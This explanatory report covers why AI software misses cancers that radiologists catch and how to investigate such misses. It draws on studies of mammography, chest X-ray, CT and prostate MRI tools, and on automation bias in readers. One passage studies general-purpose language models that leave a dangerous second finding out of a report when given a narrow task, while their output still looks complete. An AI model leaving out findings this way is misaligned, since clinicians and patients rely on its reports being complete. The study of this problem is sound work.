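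*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from the company LPIXEL on 1,847 examinations that human readers in a Japanese screening programme had marked as suspected lung cancer. The models missed between 23% and 38% of the lesions. An expert second reader decided what counted as a lesion, so a human had necessarily caught every lesion the models missed. Nobody had confirmed that the lesions were cancer. The less experienced first readers missed 41%.

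The models' detection rates fell as lesions became fainter, most sharply between those rated "subtle" and "very subtle". Yoshida and colleagues found no consistent trend across the three models among the lesions on which a model and the first reader disagreed. As in some of the breast studies, the human readers, unlike the software, could usually consult earlier images. The programme had earlier X-rays for 84% of all its examinations.

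### Lung cancer on CT

A CT scan shows the chest in slices, so overlapping structures are less of a problem. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) compared two radiologists with two Japanese products on scans of 102 patients with confirmed or suspected cancer in the lung. The scans contained 353 nodules or masses, not all of them cancers. The radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3%, Fujifilm's product found 89.2%, and Plusman's Plus.Lung.Nodule found 80.2%. Both products also made more false marks per scan than either radiologist, so an overly strict threshold probably doesn't explain their misses.

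Most surprisingly, Plusman's product was worse at detecting large tumours. Its odds of detecting a mass of 3 cm or more were about a quarter of its odds for smaller lesions, whereas in the breast data, software tended to miss small cancers. One of the radiologists found all of these large masses, and in one published example both radiologists marked a large mass that neither product detected. This is closer to a blind spot than most of the evidence so far, because a large mass should be easier to see than a small nodule. But there were only 20 of these large masses.

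Both products also missed a lung cancer growing around a cystic airspace, which both radiologists detected. Plusman's product did worse in patients with ten or more nodules, though only six patients had that many.

A lesion's position is a less convincing explanation. The odds of Fujifilm's product detecting a lesion were 0.35 times as high in the central lung as near the edge, and Watanabe and colleagues describe the product as uniquely challenged by central lesions. But one radiologist had almost the same handicap, with an odds ratio of 0.40, and the other showed a similar tendency that could have been chance. Central lesions may be hard for both software and radiologists to find.

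The researchers suggest that developers trained the products mostly on small, solitary nodules in thin-slice screening scans, whereas this hospital's scans had 5-mm slices and often showed other disease. That difference would explain why the products missed the large masses and the cystic cancer. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by running the same software on thinner slices from the same patients.

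*Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans* (2025) reports on software built to find growths inside the airways. The cancers the software missed were typically in the lobar bronchi or further out, especially in the small subsegmental branches.

Many studies of lung CT count nodules, and a missed nodule is often harmless. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026), which included 990 scans, Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion missed 23 lesions that the screening team had classed as positive or intermediate and put six more in too low a risk category. None of these 29 was a lung cancer treated before the study's cut-off date, and all 29 counted as negative under newer European criteria. Disagreement between the software and the radiology report is even weaker evidence of a missed cancer. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest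 CT* (2026) reports discrepancies between the two in 546 of 650 examinations, including differences in the number, size and location of nodules.

### Prostate cancer on MRI

Radiologists use the PI-RADS scale to rate suspicious areas in the prostate from 1 to 5, where 5 means significant cancer is very likely. Pathologists then grade any cancer found in a biopsy from 1 to 5, and doctors usually treat grade 2 and above as significant.

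*Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* (2025) describes a cancer that radiologists caught and the AI missed. Radiologists gave a PI-RADS score of 4 to an area in the left outer rear part of a 77-year-old man's prostate. The AI marked nothing, and the biopsy found a grade 3 cancer. The paper also includes a reverse case, in which radiologists gave an area at the front of the gland a score of 2, the AI gave it a 4, and the biopsy found significant cancer.

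In *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* (2026), the software missed four significant cancers at one of its settings. Radiologists rated three of them PI-RADS 3, an equivocal score, and reported no visible disease in the fourth. No stretch of cancer in any biopsy core was longer than 6 mm. These look like small, borderline cases, unlike the 77-year-old's. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (2025) reports only two patients whose significant cancer the AI missed.

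Larger numbers are available only for lesions that radiologists found suspicious. *Deep-learning computer-aided detection and classification of prostate lesions on biparametric MRI* (2026) covers 442 men. The software detected disease in 65.3% of those whom radiologists had scored 4 or 5, and in 82.1% of those scored 5. But the researchers used the radiology report as the reference standard, so some apparent misses may have been false alarms by the radiologist. *AI decision support* gives examples of such false alarms, in which the AI dismissed areas that radiologists had scored 4 and biopsy found them to be benign or low-grade.

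In *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* (2025), a radiologist accepted 72 lesions in 35 patients for biopsy. Both the AI and the radiologist had found 28 of these lesions, only the AI had found 23, and only the radiologist had found 21. Biopsies found significant cancer in 43% of the lesions that both had found and in 17% (four of 23) of those that only the AI had found. The rate was not clearly different for lesions that only the radiologist had found.

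None of these prostate studies has enough confirmed, human-caught misses to show whether they share a position or an appearance.

### General-purpose models that read images

The products above give a score, a mark or a label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs sentences. If it gives no score, an investigator has to judge from the wording whether it missed a cancer.

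AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which showed a nodule. Two radiologists judged whether each answer reported a nodule. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found 6.5% of the nodules and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B found 7.8%. The other four models were built for medical images. The best of them, LLaVA-Rad, found 27.3%, but it also raised false alarms on 29% of the normal X-rays. Google's MedGemma-4b raised no false alarms but found only 5.2%. All six are small or older models, so these figures are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

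The models missed almost every nodule, so there is little point in looking for a particular kind that they overlook. It is more informative to study cases where a model can report a finding but omits it because of how someone phrased the question.

### Findings left out under a narrow task

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this directly. The term "inattentional gap" comes from inattentional blindness, the human tendency to overlook something in plain view while concentrating on a task. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scan.

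Shin wrote 64 short text-based radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or bone damage. Each model received every scenario with three instructions. One was to report all clinically significant findings, one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and one was to report only the nodule.

The measure is a difference within the same case. Let R be 1 if the response mentions the second finding and 0 if it does not. The gap for a case is

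R(open instruction) − R(narrow instruction),

and Shin averages it only over cases where the first term is 1. A finding that the model never reports, even when asked about everything, therefore doesn't count towards the gap.

With the open instruction, all four models in the main test mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The models still completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so a reader would have seen a competent report with no sign of the omission. With the strictest instruction, none of the models ever mentioned the second finding.

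Shin also tested three larger models on 24 of the scenarios in June 2026. GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding under either narrow instruction, but many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine usable pairs for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, even though one of the instructions told it not to. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem, and the difference between developers suggests that training matters.

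One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people in the human experiments also miss things because of the task they have been given. The objection seems right for the strictest instruction, since a model that mentioned the second finding would have disobeyed it. It is weaker for the nodule work-up, which did not forbid anything.

A more serious limit for investigating missed cancers is that the text scenarios described the dangerous finding in words, so no model had to recognise it on a scan. A second experiment pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest pictures in different positions. When asked to count the ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. But these results are for a star rather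 than a tumour, and two of the 12 pictures turned out not to be X-rays. Language models also judged the responses, and Shin only did spot-checks.

A broader question can lead a model to report a finding it would otherwise omit, but it can also lead it to report one that isn't there. With the open instruction, GPT-4o described an artificial object 36% of the time on pictures with nothing pasted in, but it never did so when it was counting ribs.

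Shin partly remedied this with a second model that checked the first model's report against the original description. The second model recovered all 24 omitted findings and raised three false alerts in 24 cases that had no second finding. This test also used text, so the checker could read the omitted finding in the description.

These experiments show one way a general-purpose model could miss a cancer, but they don't include a confirmed cancer and can't show how often such misses happen. They do suggest a simple first check, which is to repeat the case with an open question. If the model then reports the lesion, the original wording probably contributed to the miss.

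### Which patterns recur

Software has trouble with faint or small lesions on mammograms and chest X-rays, and the few prostate cases suggest the same. This is the most consistent pattern, but, as in breast screening, it does little to explain why radiologists catch some cancers that the software misses.

AI also misses conspicuous cancers in other scans. Like the spiculated masses in Malmö, the Golden S sign and the large masses on CT were easy for radiologists to see. The lung examples suggest that the software may fail on cancers that don't look like the typical nodule its developers had in mind, but none of the lung or prostate researchers tested that. The software also has the disadvantage of lacking earlier images, at least for mammograms and chest X-rays.

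Other patterns depend on the scan or the model. The difficulty in detecting cancers around the root of the lung comes from the anatomy of the chest, and thick slices matter only in CT and similar scans. Only software that names diseases can call a tumour an infection. The question's wording affects only models that take instructions, since a dedicated detector such as Transpara runs the same analysis whatever the radiologist wants to know.

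## Confirming the miss and ruling out technical faults

An investigation usually starts with a single case in which a radiologist recalled a woman, a biopsy found cancer, and the software gave her examination a low score. Before looking for a blind spot in the software, investigators need to confirm that the cancer was visible on those images and that the files and settings were in order. Most of these checks take little effort, and any of them may make a deeper search unnecessary.

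### Preserving the evidence

The first step is to save everything the software received and produced, including the original image files, the examination score, and the score and position of each mark, along with the software versions and the threshold in force that day. This is urgent because an update may replace the version that produced the score. Screenshots and exported copies are poor substitutes for the original files, whose headers record details such as which machine took the image and what software it was running.

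The investigator needs the software versions of both the mammography machine and the AI product. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) explains that, since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray images, including the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone doesn't show which version scored an examination in the month of an update, so the exact date is worth recording too.

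A score is hard to interpret without the software version. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used Transpara 1.7.3, and any region scoring 60 or more gave the whole examination the top score of 10. In version 2.1.0, a region must reach 75 to count as elevated risk, so "region score 65" could mean the top category in one version and an intermediate finding in the other. A new version doesn't always have a new algorithm, however. The manufacturer says that 1.7.3 uses the same one as 1.7.0.

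### Confirming the cancer and its position

The pathology report establishes that there was a cancer, and later scans help show where it was. Even research teams with good records find mistakes at this stage. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, started with 49 interval cancers from a screening trial in Bergen, Norway, and dropped three. One was a mislabeled screen-detected cancer. The other two were found in tissue from breast reduction surgery, and nobody knew where in the breast they had been.

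When radiologists could not see a cancer on the screening images, the researchers located it using ultrasound, MRI and ordinary mammograms, then compared its position with the marks from Transpara 2.1.0. A mark counted as correct if the highest-scoring region overlapped the biopsied site on at least one of the two views.

The software had marked something in 27 of the remaining 46 cases, but the mark was on the cancer in only 16. In the other 11, an investigator who looked only at the examination score might have concluded that the software had detected the cancer. Checking both views is important because ten of the 16 correct marks matched the cancer on only one view.

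Moshina and colleagues suggest that their rule may have been too strict, and that it would be better to grade marks by whether they are in the correct breast, the correct quarter of the breast or the exact location of the cancer. The same grading would help with a single case, because a mark a centimetre from the cancer may mean that the software responded to part of it, while a mark in the other breast is no evidence that it responded to the cancer.

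### Reading the scan again without knowing the answer

A radiologist who knows that a woman had cancer, and where, will find the cancer easier to see. This hindsight bias can make a faint lesion seem like one any competent reader should have caught. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called some of them positive more often than reviewers who read them unknowingly during routine screening.

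To limit the bias, several radiologists should read the scan before anyone tells them about the case. The scan should be mixed with normal examinations so that they can't assume every image contains a cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, three radiologists each read a set of interval cancers with 90 normal mammograms mixed in. If any of them found an examination suspicious, they discussed it together.

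An informed review follows the blind one, with the diagnosis, the biopsy site and the later images available. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* used both kinds of review for 110 examinations of women whose cancers were found after a negative screen. In the blind review, all five radiologists scored 53 of the 110 as negative. The researchers classed those 53 as true negatives and discussed only the other 57. In the informed review for *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, the reviewers looked at each screening examination before the mammogram taken at diagnosis, to limit hindsight bias.

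Reviewers commonly sort interval cancers into three grades:

- True negative: the screening images show nothing at the cancer site that called for a recall.
- Minimal signs: something is visible in retrospect, but it is too subtle to count as a reader's mistake.
- False negative: there is an obvious finding at the site, which the readers overlooked or misjudged.

Moshina and colleagues split the middle grade into "significant" signs, which were subtle findings that would not necessarily justify a recall, and "non-specific" signs, which did not justify one. Three radiologists graded the 46 Bergen cancers together in August 2025. They did not see the AI results, but they knew every case was a cancer and had the biopsy site and later images. Because this was an informed review, hindsight may have led them to grade some cancers as more visible. The table combines their grades with the software's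 results. A few counts come from subtracting published ones.

| Radiologists' grade | Cancers | AI score 1–7, no mark | AI marked the cancer | AI marked another place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimal signs, significant | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimal signs, non-specific | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| True negative | 19 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **46** | **19** | **16** | **11** |

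The software failed to mark the cancer in 30 of the 46 cases. In 18 of those 30, the radiologists found nothing at the site that called for a recall, even though they knew where to look. Only three had an obvious finding, and another five had significant minimal signs. Of the 19 true negatives, 17 were detected more than a year after screening, so many of them were probably fast-growing tumours that were not yet visible at screening.

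Looking at the later images first is risky because someone who has just seen a dense, spiculated mass may read those features back into the earlier image. In the review, all eight false-negative cancers were masses with spiculated edges on the mammograms taken at diagnosis, and six were denser than the surrounding tissue. On the screening images, the radiologists described seven of the eight as masses, of which five had spiculated edges and five were no denser than normal tissue.

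These were interval cancers, so the original radiologists had missed them too. When a radiologist caught the cancer that the software missed, the blind readings show how unusual that was. If four out of five new readers flag the site, the cancer was conspicuous and the software's failure needs an explanation. If only one does, the case was borderline for humans as well. If none does, the original radiologist may have relied on an earlier mammogram, a symptom or, as with one woman in Malmö, an enlarged lymph node. Repeating the reading with that information would test this.

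### Looking for a technical fault

Little has been published on how often technical faults cause misses. Of the seven studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, only one reported technical failures by the AI. Researchers can also exclude examinations that the software did not score, which is reasonable when measuring accuracy but hides failures that matter in a clinic.

In a hypothetical example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head CT scans up the reporting queue, but the product is not approved for children. A radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the AI will. The scan then waits several hours for a radiologist. The software was never meant to assess this scan, so it didn't misjudge the bleed. The same confusion is possible in breast screening if staff can't tell "no suspicious finding" from "no result".

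For a mammogram, the main things to check are:

- Whether the software received all four views. If one is missing, it may have lost the only view on which the cancer was clear.
- Whether processing finished without errors. The error log should show this, and it is also worth checking that the software did not cut off the edge of the breast when it removed the background.
- Whether each image has the correct side on its label. A left breast labelled as right can put the mark on the wrong side, and it can confuse software that compares the two breasts.
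- Whether the woman has implants or has had surgery, and whether the manufacturer supports such cases. Implants can hide tissue and change the brightness of the whole image.
- Whether the breast was well positioned and firmly compressed. Poor compression leaves the tissue thicker and more blurred. Compressing the image file too heavily can also remove fine detail, such as small calcifications.
- Whether brightness and contrast match other images from the same machine. A setting or an update may have changed them in a way that a radiologist would hardly notice.

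Poor images can mislead radiologists too. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* lists image quality and positioning among the reasons they miss cancers. An image that let a radiologist see the cancer may still have been unsuitable for the software.

Finding a fault doesn't prove that it caused the miss. Where possible, the investigator should correct the fault and rerun the software on the examination. If the software now flags the cancer, the fault is a good explanation. If the score stays low, the investigator has to keep looking for the cause.

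### Running the same files again

Even when the investigator finds no fault, rerunning the saved files with the same software version and settings is worthwhile. The software normally gives the same files the same score, so a different score means something has changed. The first run may have failed partway, or the saved files may differ from those the software originally received. An unchanged score makes a temporary failure unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a lasting fault, such as a wrong label in the file, which would affect both runs.

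The next step is to try the versions released just before and after the one in use. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations, including 737 with cancers found at screening. Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 642 of these cancers (87.1%), and version 2.1 gave it to 689 (93.5%).

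Despite this overall improvement, scores fell from 10 for 11 cancers, while they rose to 10 for 58. For one of the 58, a 4 mm invasive cancer in a 53-year-old woman, the examination score rose from 5 to 10. Both radiologists had rated three of the 11 cancers with lower scores as at least moderately suspicious, so an update can create a new miss even when the cancer is fairly easy to see.

The newer version gave the top score to 10.7% of all examinations, up from 10.1%, so little of its improvement came from simply flagging more women. But it also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, 963 compared with 774 for the older version.

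If the previous or next version flags the cancer, the image contains enough information for software to detect it, and the miss is specific to one version. That doesn't identify the cause. According to the company, version 2.1 had a changed algorithm, more training data from different machines and centres, and a new method of sampling those data. Any of these could have changed a score. Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the improvement, although asymmetries were more common among the invasive cancers whose scores rose than among those whose scores stayed below 10 (26% versus 15%).

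A test set with known outcomes can speed up this kind of check because researchers don't have to wait years for follow-up. In a smaller British comparison, researchers tested two consecutive versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG on 600 cases from PERFORMS, a scheme that regularly tests the people who read mammograms for the NHS. The area under the curve (the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer) was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newer version had higher sensitivity than human readers (88.7% against 83.2%) and higher specificity (88.2% against 79.0%).

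Those results are reassuring about the update as a whole, but individual scores can change even when the average doesn't. In the Norwegian study, the two versions gave the top score to 90 and 89 of the 200 interval cancers, but 23 cancers had moved up to that score and 24 had dropped below it. An investigator therefore has to run the missed case itself through both versions to see whether its score changed.

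### How far the score fell below the threshold

A near miss is easier to explain than a score close to zero. Random noise, a slight difference in positioning or a strict threshold could each be enough to cause one. Noise as large as Alström and colleagues measured with their phantom could account for many near misses, but it is much less likely to explain a very low score on a mass that several radiologists can see. When the score is very low, the investigator should return to the technical checks and then look for causes inside the network, which are covered in the section on why a network can pass over what a radiologist sees.

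In the Norwegian data, most cancers that scored below the maximum of 10 scored close to it. With version 2.1, 48 of the 737 screen-detected cancers scored less than 10. Of these, 28 scored 9, ten scored 8, and ten scored 7 or less. A score of 9 or 10 puts an examination in roughly the most suspicious fifth of all examinations. With version 1.7, 32 cancers scored 7 or less, including five with the lowest possible score.

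These scores are for the whole examination and may not come from the cancer. The lesion's own score is more useful, but the screen may not show it. By default, Transpara 2.1.0 marks only regions that score above 42. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, researchers using Transpara 1.5.0 could click on an unmarked lesion to get its score. The possible scores were 0 and 27 to 95, so a 0 may cover a range of weak responses. If the product on site has no such function, the manufacturer may be able to supply the score.

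### How a machine update changed the scores in Aberdeen

A score's distance from the threshold also depends on whether the threshold suits the machines that took the images. Researchers in Aberdeen found this when they tested Mia, a product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The images came from five mammography units of the same make and model. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its preset threshold was 0.1117. Kheiron had calibrated the threshold on several kinds of machine, including an older model from the same manufacturer, but had not evaluated it on the model used in Aberdeen.

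In the main test set of 45,444 examinations, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women, compared with about 5% recalled by the screening service. Mia flagged 298 of the 303 screen-detected cancers, but no programme could recall half the women it screens. The network still separated cancers from normal examinations well, with an area under the curve of 0.95, so the main problem was where the threshold was set.

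The researchers gave the company another set of examinations so it could calibrate a new threshold for the site. When they applied the first new threshold, 0.2938, they noticed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five mammography units, at different times. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, about three times as high.

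The Mia software did not change during the study. The fifth unit, a mobile one, did not get the upgrade. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in a similar range, and sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it. The upgrade changed the images in a way that greatly affected the software but had no clear effect on the radiologists.

The company then set separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). Mia's overall recall rate in the test set fell to 13.0%, and it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers (91.4%). The first human reader had flagged 261 while recalling 5.4% of the women. Calibration was necessary, but it turned 21 cancers that Mia had flagged at the preset threshold into misses. The change of threshold is the immediate reason Mia missed those 21, but it doesn't explain why they scored lower than the others.

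A shift in the other direction would be harder to spot than the error in Aberdeen, which produced a flood of false alarms. Suppose a service sets its threshold at 0.4319 for the newer machine software, then adds a unit that still runs the older version. An examination from that unit scoring 0.35 would go unflagged, although the proper threshold for the unit is 0.2712. Staff would see fewer flags and perhaps a lighter workload. The missed cancers might not appear until women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

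The share of examinations that the software flags would give an earlier warning. A unit that screens 400 women a month and flags 13% of them produces about 52 flags. A threefold fall would leave about 17, and the drop should be noticeable within a month or two. The same unit would find only about three cancers a month, too few to reveal a change in sensitivity so quickly. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends using the flag rate to detect changes between full audits, especially after any change to scanners or software. To investigate a past case, an investigator can plot the monthly flag rate for the machine that took the images. A sudden fall shortly before the miss would suggest a technical cause, and other women screened on that machine might then need to be rechecked.

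### Running other algorithms

If the files and settings seem sound, running other products on the same images can show whether the miss is specific to one product. In the 2023 RSNA challenge, for example, more than 1,500 teams submitted algorithms for detecting breast cancer. Researchers tested 1,537 of these on 10,830 single-breast examinations from the United States and Australia. Median sensitivity was only 27.6%, and the median recall rate was 1.7%. In *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, Allegretto reports a sensitivity of 48.6% for the top-ranked algorithm.

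These low figures partly reflect strict thresholds. Yan Chen, who led the analysis, told RSNA that the teams had tuned them to avoid false alarms. The algorithms also missed different cancers. When the researchers counted a cancer as caught if any of the top three algorithms flagged it, sensitivity rose to 60.7%, and with the top ten to 67.8%. The recall rate for the ten together was only 3.5%. Between them, the other nine therefore flagged more than a third of the cancers that the top algorithm had missed.

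If another algorithm flags a missed cancer in the right place, and doesn't raise far more false alarms in general, the image was good enough for software to detect the cancer. The investigator can then concentrate on the product that failed, including its threshold. With ten algorithms, though, one may flag a case by luck or because of a harmless spot nearby, so checking the position of the mark is important.

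All ten missed the 6 mm spiculated mass described earlier, a visible cancer in a 69-year-old woman. The ten together missed 32.2% of the cancers in the test, so a miss shared by all of them was fairly common at those thresholds. Without the scores, nobody can tell how close this cancer came to being flagged.

The case's subgroups don't explain the miss either. The woman's cancer was invasive and came from the Australian site. Allegretto reports higher sensitivity for Australian examinations (68.1%) than for American ones (52%), and for invasive cancers (68%) than for non-invasive ones (43.8%). The cancer's small size may have contributed, but a single case can't show that.

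A shared miss makes a fault in one product's installation less likely, provided that each algorithm ran separately. The image file could still be at fault, because all the algorithms would have received the same one. The cancer could also have been visible, as this mass was. The ten algorithms' results aren't fully independent either. The organisers gave every team the same training set of about 11,000 screening images, and teams could add other public data, so many algorithms may have learned from the same examples and have the same weaknesses.

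Many of the challenge algorithms are open source, so a hospital with the right technical staff could run some of them on a missed case. It would first need to use local examinations to set each algorithm's threshold so that they all raised false alarms at similar rates. Otherwise, one algorithm might appear to catch the cancer only because it flags more examinations overall.

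## Whether a radiologist still catches what the AI misses

Finding the cause of a miss can take months, and the service usually keeps using the same software in the meantime. If a weakness in the software caused the miss, the next woman with a similar cancer will also get a low score. Whether anyone notices her cancer depends on how the service divides the reading between software and radiologists.

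### The same cancer in four arrangements

Suppose the software scores a cancer, visible as a spiculated mass, at 3 out of 100, and four out of five radiologists would flag it without AI. Under ordinary double reading, if the two radiologists' misses were independent, the chance that at least one of them flags it would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The actual chance would be somewhat lower, because a cancer that one reader overlooks is often hard for the other to see too.

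| Arrangement | Who reads the low-scoring examination | Chance that a radiologist flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Software as an aid to two radiologists | Two radiologists, who can see the software's marks | 96% |
| Software as one of the two readers | One radiologist | 80% |
| Software as triage | One radiologist instead of two | 80% |
| Software alone on low scores | Nobody | 0% |

These chances assume that the software's output doesn't influence the radiologists.

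When the software acts as one of the two readers, a cancer that only the radiologist flags goes to a discussion, which may not end in a recall. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, two radiologists and Lunit's software read each examination. According to DOTmed, the discussions led to a recall for 57.2% of the women flagged by both radiologists, 38.6% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Most of these women did not have cancer, and a lone flag often reflects a weaker sign, so 14.2% is not the chance that a real cancer leads to a recall.

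Triage sends low-scoring examinations to one radiologist and the rest to two. The Norwegian data covered earlier allow a rough check on the 80% figure. For 21 of the 69 screen-detected cancers that scored below 10, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. A single reader would have missed about half of those 21, and so would have caught around 85% of the 69.

In the last arrangement, no radiologist checks the examinations that AI doesn't rate as high risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal to send only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist. In a test on 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. Radiologists had caught all of those missed cancers, but in a live service they would not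 have seen the examinations.

### What the MASAI trial measured

The strongest evidence on triage comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software sorted examinations into single or double reading and helped radiologists detect cancers. At least one radiologist read every examination.

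The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion. The interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

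Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers but not in-situ ones. In extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

These are good results for radiologists and software working together, but they reveal little about the software's own misses. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Suppose a blind spot in the software caused screening to miss ten cancers in the AI group that two radiologists would have caught. Without the blind spot, screening would have found 348 cancers, but nobody comparing 338 with 262 would suspect a loss. If the single radiologist caught all ten anyway, the outcomes would show no sign of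 the blind spot.

The lack of a gain for in-situ cancers doesn't prove that the software has a blind spot either. Radiologists may have dismissed in-situ cancers that the software flagged, or they may already find most in-situ cancers without help. To look for a blind spot, researchers would need the software's score and mark for each cancer, grouped by features much more specific than age or density.

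### How a silent AI lowers suspicion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Some reliance is reasonable. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the software flags 90% of them and 10% of the healthy women, then fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged women have cancer. A radiologist who has learned this from experience may search an unflagged image less thoroughly, and so miss a visible cancer that the software also missed.

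*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with marks from Lunit's AI software on the screen. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. Median sensitivity for those 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers caught to five or six.

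Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers paused to look at a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they caught nearly 50% fewer of these cancers with AI, so readers may have looked at some of them and dismissed them.

On 14 examinations of healthy women where the software raised a false alarm, readers flagged fewer women with AI than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured them. In one normal case that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes, the software displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers may also have been more reluctant to recall women in the second round. Every reader did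 the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate that reluctance from the effect of a missing mark.

The software was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in routine screening. The effect in practice could be smaller than 32 percentage points. It could also be larger, because a radiologist who works for months with software that is nearly always right has more reason to trust it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change in performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

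*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish experiment, measured the effect across a whole set of cases, not only those the AI got wrong. AI support reduced sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut mean reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. This too looks like a general shift towards recalling fewer women, though sensitivity fell much less across all cancers than it did for those the software missed.

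Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The readers were choosing a category with a suggested answer in front of them, so these figures don't translate directly into missed cancers.

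Reading the images before seeing the AI output may not do much to stop radiologists from following its mistakes. Researchers in Milan secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that readers followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own judgement, they changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9%. Only six radiologists took part. Highlighting the areas behind the AI's rating roughly halved both rates, according to *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*.

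If the missing mark lowered each radiologist's chance of flagging the invented cancer by the same proportion as in the English experiment, that chance would fall from 80% to 44%. Two radiologists who both see the unmarked screen would then have a 69% chance of flagging it between them, and the single reader in triage would have 44%. A radiologist who can't see the software's result would still have an 80% chance. Hiding the result from a single radiologist could therefore improve the chance of catching this cancer more than adding a second radiologist who can see the result.

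### Telling the reader who read first

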